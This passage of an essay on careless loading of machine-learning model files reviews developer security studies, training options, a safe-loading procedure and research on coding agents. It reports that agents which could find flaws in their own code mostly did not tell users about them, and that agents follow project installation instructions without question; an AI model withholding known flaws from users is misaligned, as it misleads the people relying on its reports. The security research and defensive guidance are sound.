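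The team later extended the experiment to 40 students. According to *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, only two of the 20 students given no instructions about security attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who were given them.

Several students said they would have been more careful if they had been working for a real company. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes how the team tested this by hiring 43 freelancers who believed they were working for a start-up. The freelancers behaved much like the students. Another 36 developers, employed by companies, wrote more secure code than the students, but they too did significantly better when explicitly asked for security. The company developers' advantage over the students is slight evidence against the idea that people keep their student habits, though companies may simply hire more careful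 people.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI assistants in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026). In 2024 they gave the task to 80 freelancers, 94% of whom had a university degree, in four groups of 20.

| Instruction | First submitted passwords in plain text (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 |
| Both | 6 |

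(The text of the paper gives seven for the last group, but its table of individual results and its overall total both imply six.)

The researchers then asked the people whose code stored passwords in plain text to make it secure. Of the 15 who had received no instruction at first, 14 submitted new code that hashed the passwords. They evidently knew how to do it, or could find out within hours, and had only needed a prompt to think of it.

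Advice from an assistant did not always provide that reason. In a smaller study with students, ChatGPT recommended a secure hash function to one student while answering a different question, and the student copied every other suggestion but not that one. This was in 2023, and current assistants write much more of the code themselves, so the plain-text figures might be lower today.

In *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users*, Acar and colleagues gave security-related programming tasks to 307 active GitHub users. Participants' results varied with years of experience, but did not differ significantly between students and non-students, professional and non-professional developers, or people with and without a security background.

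These programmers put function before security without training in machine learning research. Low alertness to security therefore also occurs outside machine learning, although it may be more common within it. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, people in data science roles were somewhat less familiar with secure development than software developers were.

The experiments have two limits as evidence about model files. Most of the participants were students or graduates, so the results rule out only research training as the cause, not university education in general. The experiments also tested password storage, where the mistake is failing to add a protection, whereas the mistake in opening a malicious pickle is failing to notice a danger. This difference probably makes the outlook for model files worse. Most participants didn't think about security until asked to, even though passwords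 are obviously sensitive, and a line of code that loads a model gives much less hint of a risk.

### Five explanations and what they predict

Academic training is one of several possible reasons for carelessness with model files, and it combines a lack of instruction with the incentives of research. The following predictions would help tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
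|---|---|
| Missing instruction | People who have learned that model files can run code load them more safely than colleagues who haven't |
| Research incentives | The same person takes more care with a product than with an experiment |
| Tool defaults | Behaviour changes when the tool changes, even if nobody has learned anything |
| Rare attacks | People take more care after an attack that affects them, then gradually relax |
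| Divided responsibility | People check less when they have a security team to rely on |

The prediction about defaults has the best support. Most of the move to safer file formats seems to have come from changes in tools. Elhage notes that pickle is much less common among users of TensorFlow and JAX, Google's machine learning frameworks. Researchers use those frameworks too, and there is no obvious reason to think their education is very different. However, defaults are a better explanation of people's behavior than of their awareness.

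Optional protection is much less effective. In the experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, half of the students had a framework with a ready-made function for storing passwords securely, but they had to choose to use it. In that half, none of the students who weren't told to be secure used the function.

A lack of training is a poor general explanation, because 14 of 15 freelancers could fix their code once somebody asked. It is more convincing for specific mistakes. A reminder to think about security won't help a developer who believes that the remote code flag only loads metadata, because she doesn't know that she is about to run a program.

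Incentives affect security outside universities too. Naiakshina and colleagues cite an analysis of 150 websites in which content sites, whose operators had little incentive to secure them, had the worst password security, while sites that stored payment details did better. If a client who asks for a working registration page puts much the same pressure on a programmer as a conference that asks for reproducible results, it is misleading to call that pressure academic.

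The interviews by Mink and colleagues directly support divided responsibility as an explanation, and the pattern isn't limited to machine learning. *ImmediateShortTerm3MthsAfterThatLOL* (2025), a survey of 863 developers, finds that they turn first to their managers and teams for help with security. But people without a security team don't necessarily check more, since most of the Hugging Face users Jiang and colleagues interviewed relied on a model's popularity.

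Engineers may be relaxed about security because attacks are rare, and the attacks of 2026 make it possible to test this. Researchers could compare public code from before and after a widely reported attack to see whether more people turned on protections or pinned exact versions, and whether the change lasted.

The password experiments can't separate all of these causes, because a request for security reminds people of the danger, shows that the client cares about it and makes it part of their job. The large effect of asking is therefore consistent with incentives, divided responsibility and forgetfulness.

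A better test of whether academic training is the cause would ask doctoral graduates in product teams and self-taught programmers in research groups to do the same task with a model from an unfamiliar account. The graduates should be less careful if education is the cause, while the self-taught programmers should be less careful if the demands of research are. If most people in both groups accept whatever the loading library does, the library's default behavior matters more than either explanation.

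## What security training for machine learning teams should cover

According to an Open Source Security Foundation figure quoted in *Secure coding for web applications* (2025), 53% of developers have never had any training in secure coding. There is little good evidence on how well such training works, though a course for ML practitioners seems an obvious remedy. None of the studies below tested a course on model files.

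### Evidence that teaching helps

In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad and colleagues report that, among 12 professionals surveyed, those with a security background or an education in privacy were more concerned about adversarial machine learning, while a machine learning background made no difference. This seems to support teaching, but only the result for privacy education (p = 0.001) would pass a Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard against chance findings. For the six tests they ran, the correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083.

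That figure is an arithmetic mistake. The paper's formula, applied to its published counts, gives 0.18. The formula also gives the probability of only one exact set of answers, whereas Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of every result at least as unlikely. The full test gives about 0.73 for privacy education and 0.07 for security education, and none of the six results is significant even at the 0.05 level.

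The survey measured "concern" with a question about how relevant security is to machine learning. Three of the five people with no security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with one of the seven who had some. The survey therefore does not support the idea that security education makes people more concerned.

The same team also built two exercises modeled on capture-the-flag contests, in which people solve security puzzles to reveal a hidden text. Fifteen Carnegie Mellon University students, recruited as "security or CTF enthusiasts", had 15 minutes for each. In the first, they typed sentences into a small classifier, which retrained on every input, until it was at least 80% confident about six test sentences. Twelve succeeded, but this exercise was ordinary training presented as a spy story, not an attack. The second did require an attack, in which students had to feed a bakery's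 chatbot misleading messages until it mistook the shop's best-selling cookie for another product. None of them managed it.

Kakkad and colleagues measured students' opinions before and after a contest. Afterwards, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such contests were a good way to learn about machine learning. They were slightly less sure that the contests were good for learning security. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what anyone had learned. The attack was also data poisoning, not code execution, so the results don't show whether students became more careful about opening pickle files from strangers.

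Studies that measured skills are more encouraging, at least in the short term. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers practised securing five code samples with a tool that finds flaws, then repeated ten earlier tasks without it. Those who used the researchers' tool seemed to learn more than those who used a comparison tool. They improved more at checking a program's input than at avoiding subtle memory errors. Some of the improvement may come from remembering the ten tasks.

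Very few studies check whether the effect lasts. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025) followed novices learning to find bugs, a different skill from security. After a three-week break, a group that had worked without structured guidance slipped back to 31 minutes per task, while two groups that had guidance held steady at 25 and 22 minutes. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Education for Software Developers* (2026) reviewed eight research papers and 15 courses on new encryption methods. No paper clearly showed that learners could apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar task. One reported scores after four weeks, but in too little detail to establish that the learning had lasted. None of the courses reported either kind of result.

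Giving people a tool can have a large, immediate effect. In *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024), people with an AI security assistant typically solved all six challenges, while those without it solved two. This result doesn't show how much people remember once they no longer have the assistant.

Nobody seems to have taught ML practitioners about model files and then checked how they load the files. A company that runs a course could collect this evidence fairly cheaply. *AuraForge* (2026), a project on training coding agents to write secure code, tests repairs to Keras with a "canary", harmless planted code that only creates a file. A trainer could put a canary in a model, ask staff to evaluate the model a month after the course, and count the computers on which the file appears. Colleagues who haven't taken the course yet would be the comparison group.

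### A syllabus based on known failures

Most respondents in the Milan survey already had some idea of the danger, so a general lecture on it would be a poor use of time. Each topic in this syllabus addresses a specific mistake researchers have documented.

| Topic | Documented failure | What people should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Files and settings that can run code | Developers worried about `safe_mode=False` but not `weights_only=False`, or thought the remote code flag only loads metadata | Look at a loading line and work out whether it can run code, and whose |
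| Scanner labels | Hugging Face marked attacks "Safe" when no scanner could read the format | Stop at a warning, but not rely on the absence of one |
| Origin and version | Attackers imitated OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, or changed a file after publishing it | Trace a model to its publisher and pin an exact version |
| Isolation and credentials | Malicious models collected passwords and access keys | Load an unfamiliar model where there is nothing to steal |
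| Calling the security team | Practitioners assumed that the security team was already protecting them | Name the person to call and the situations that require it |

The lesson on safety settings also has to cover functions that have no such setting. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* searched public code for uses of models that a security company had flagged, and found 533 places where a program loaded one in a way that could trigger unsafe deserialization. In 272 of these, the programmer had called a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard of its own, such as `pipeline` in Transformers or `YOLO` in Ultralytics. In the other 261, the programmer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. In another 48 places, the programmer had set the remote code flag.

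The 261 cases probably overstate the danger, because current versions of PyTorch use the safe mode when `weights_only` is left out. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious either. But the 272 lines contain no suspicious settings, which is a good reason not to teach people to look only for those.

A short list of names would cover most of what people need to recognise: `pickle.load`, `joblib.load`, `allow_pickle=True`, `weights_only=False`, `safe_mode=False`, `trust_remote_code=True` and `trust_repo`. The course should also give people a safe line of loading code to copy. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which Android developers who used Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books. In one password study, however, copying and pasting improved security, so the effect presumably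 depends on what people copy.

Digregorio and colleagues advise treating scanners only as a first line of defence. A model's labels also don't carry over to versions that other people adapt from it. Apart from test models, the most widely used flagged model in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* was a text classifier with 24 adapted versions. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of those versions, and only four had moved to safetensors.

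The same study found no check of a model's publisher or checksum in any of the recurring patterns it extracted from 1,156 Python files. Many programs had a condition before the loading line, but it only determined which model to load or whether to download it. Some programmers may have checked the publisher in a web browser, which leaves no trace in code. Besides pinning an exact version, Hugging Face recommends using trusted sources, reading the repository's code and doing a dry run, which lists what a download would fetch. Loading libraries don't warn about flagged models, so people have to remember these steps.

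Based on its analysis of Kaggle, NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends that researchers keep access keys out of their code and use a secrets manager (a program that stores keys and provides them when needed) or short-lived tokens. It advises teams that can't avoid pickle to verify each file without loading it, for example by comparing its checksum with a known value. It also suggests asking how much damage one simple mistake could do and separating networks accordingly.

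The lesson on calling the security team should include what to do after a mistake. Someone who has just opened a suspicious model needs to report it within minutes, because stolen keys keep working until somebody cancels them. People won't report that quickly if they expect a reprimand.

### One unfamiliar model, due today

A researcher has to add an unfamiliar language model to a comparison by this evening. When she tries to load it, Transformers stops and asks her to set the remote code flag. She could do that and have the model running within minutes. A safer sequence looks like this, with rough estimates of the time each step takes:

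1. Look for a way to avoid the flag. A newer release of Transformers may include the architecture, in which case she doesn't need the publisher's code. This takes ten minutes, plus any trouble that the upgrade causes.
2. Find out who published the model. She should follow a link from the laboratory's website or the paper instead of relying on the name. This takes two minutes. If there is no such link, she should treat the code as a stranger's.
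3. Pin the version by copying its identifier, called a commit hash. This takes a minute, but she won't receive later corrections.
4. Read the Python files in that version. Model code mostly does arithmetic on arrays, so she should look for anything that contacts a server, starts another program, reads passwords or runs text as code. A few hundred lines take about half an hour. She will probably catch a crude attack, but a skilled attacker could get past her.
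5. Load the model on a temporary virtual machine that has none of her credentials or shared folders. This takes an hour if she has to set it up herself, or a few minutes if her team keeps one ready. A container is quicker but weaker, as one version of the fake Qwen2 models could break out of it.
6. Copy out only the scores, as plain text, and delete the machine. This takes almost no time. If she saved the results as a pickle, malicious code could follow her back to her own computer.

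The download and the loading can be separate, so that the publisher's code never runs with a network connection:

```python
path = snapshot_download("new-lab/new-model", revision="<commit hash>")
# switch off the network here
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    path, trust_remote_code=True, use_safetensors=True)
```

The first command only fetches files. In the last one, `use_safetensors=True` makes the library refuse weights stored as a pickle. If the repository takes some of its code from another repository, loading should fail with the network off. Such a failure means she hasn't read all the code that would have run.

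The sequence takes just under an hour with a virtual machine ready and nearly two hours without one. If she has only 15 minutes, she should spend them on isolation, which limits the damage from code she would have misread. If the model has to run on a shared cluster beside unreleased weights, she should call the security team first. They may not answer before the evening, in which case she has to leave the model out and her table will be one row shorter.

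Trainees should do this exercise under a real time limit, with a canary in one of several repositories. A description of the six steps would teach them much less about which ones they skip when they're in a hurry.

### Loading code written by AI agents

An AI coding agent, rather than the researcher, often writes the code that loads a model file. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

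No study from 2026 appears to measure whether agents choose safe settings when they load models. The closest evidence comes from the team's experiments, one of which used 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code critical to memory safety and asked an agent to write it again. Each project had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was mostly secure or mostly insecure.

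All five agents wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. With a general reminder to follow good security practice, its rate was 100% in the secure projects but only 68% in the insecure ones. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote complete web applications beside unrelated ones, where the presence of insecure applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 points.

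When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time. But three of the five agents never warned the user about the flaw in their final messages, and the best did so in only 11.8% of cases. Like the students who stored passwords in plain text, the agents did better when somebody asked about security.

A loading setting is simpler than a memory error, so these rates may not carry over. If the copying does carry over, a project that already has `weights_only=False` in ten places is likely to get another. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that agents follow installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning names, sources or versions. They might also unquestioningly follow a model page's recommendation to use the remote code flag.

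Other results are less worrying. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found no unsafe deserialization in code from seven AI tools, although nine of its 81 requests were meant to provoke it. However, it tested models as old as Claude 3 and GPT-4o, and relied on GPT-4o to look for this flaw. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had received no comments, and found that 98.53% left the number of security flaws in the project unchanged. Unsafe deserialization was among both the flaws that the rest added and those they removed.

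Someone reviewing an agent's loading code should check five things:

- whether the change contains any of the names on the list above, or a function such as `pipeline` that can load a pickle without a visible setting
- whether the program falls back to full pickle loading when the safe mode fails
- whether a helper function or a variable defined elsewhere hides which model the program loads
- whether the code pins an exact version
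- who made the file, which the code usually can't show

Software can do part of this. The code checker SonarQube has a rule, listed by Mignard and colleagues, that warns about PyTorch's loading function. According to its description, the rule applies whenever someone loads a model with that function, so a person still has to sort the harmless calls from the dangerous ones. NVIDIA recommends running such checks before code leaves the programmer's computer, and has released lintML, which combines the two scanners from its Kaggle study.

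Reviewers also need to check what a test proves. *AuraForge* describes a flaw in Keras that let a pickle inside a model run code despite safe mode. The vulnerable version raised an error only after the planted code had run, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the error for proof that Keras had blocked the attack. One proposed repair did block the attack but failed the human-written test because its error message used different words. Checking for a canary file, which the planted code would create if it ran, gave the correct result in both cases.

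### Safer defaults, internal stores and the exceptions

Because the evidence for training is so weak, a company might do better to spend the money on its tools. A default such as PyTorch's weights-only loading protects a new employee from the first day and doesn't fade after three weeks. NVIDIA's team makes the general point that "defaults are sticky". *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* notes that programs using Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and other frameworks often download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so better checks in those functions would protect users of many frameworks.

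NVIDIA also suggests keeping internal stores of "known good" libraries and datasets, and a team could do the same for models. In a team of 50, one person could spend half an hour reading carefully before approving a model, instead of all 50 making hurried decisions. That person would convert the model to safetensors if possible and record the version, and everyone else would download that copy.

The main drawback is delay, which NVIDIA acknowledges. Researchers often want a model in the week it comes out, when the store is least likely to have it. If approval is slow, some of them will download the model directly. A mistake by the person who checks the models would also affect the whole company.

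Neither measure removes the need for judgement, because weights-only loading still rejects some popular models and some new architectures need the remote code flag. Digregorio and colleagues point out that lists of permitted functions can end up leaving the decision to the user, as in Skops. The user then has to know what they are approving.

Most staff could learn in an hour to recognise an exception, leave the protection on and ask a particular colleague. The few people who run the model store need a longer course, including how to read a model's code, list a pickle's instructions without running them and test a loader with a canary. They also have to answer questions quickly, because a researcher with a deadline may wait until the afternoon but is unlikely to wait a week when she could type `trust_remote_code=True`.
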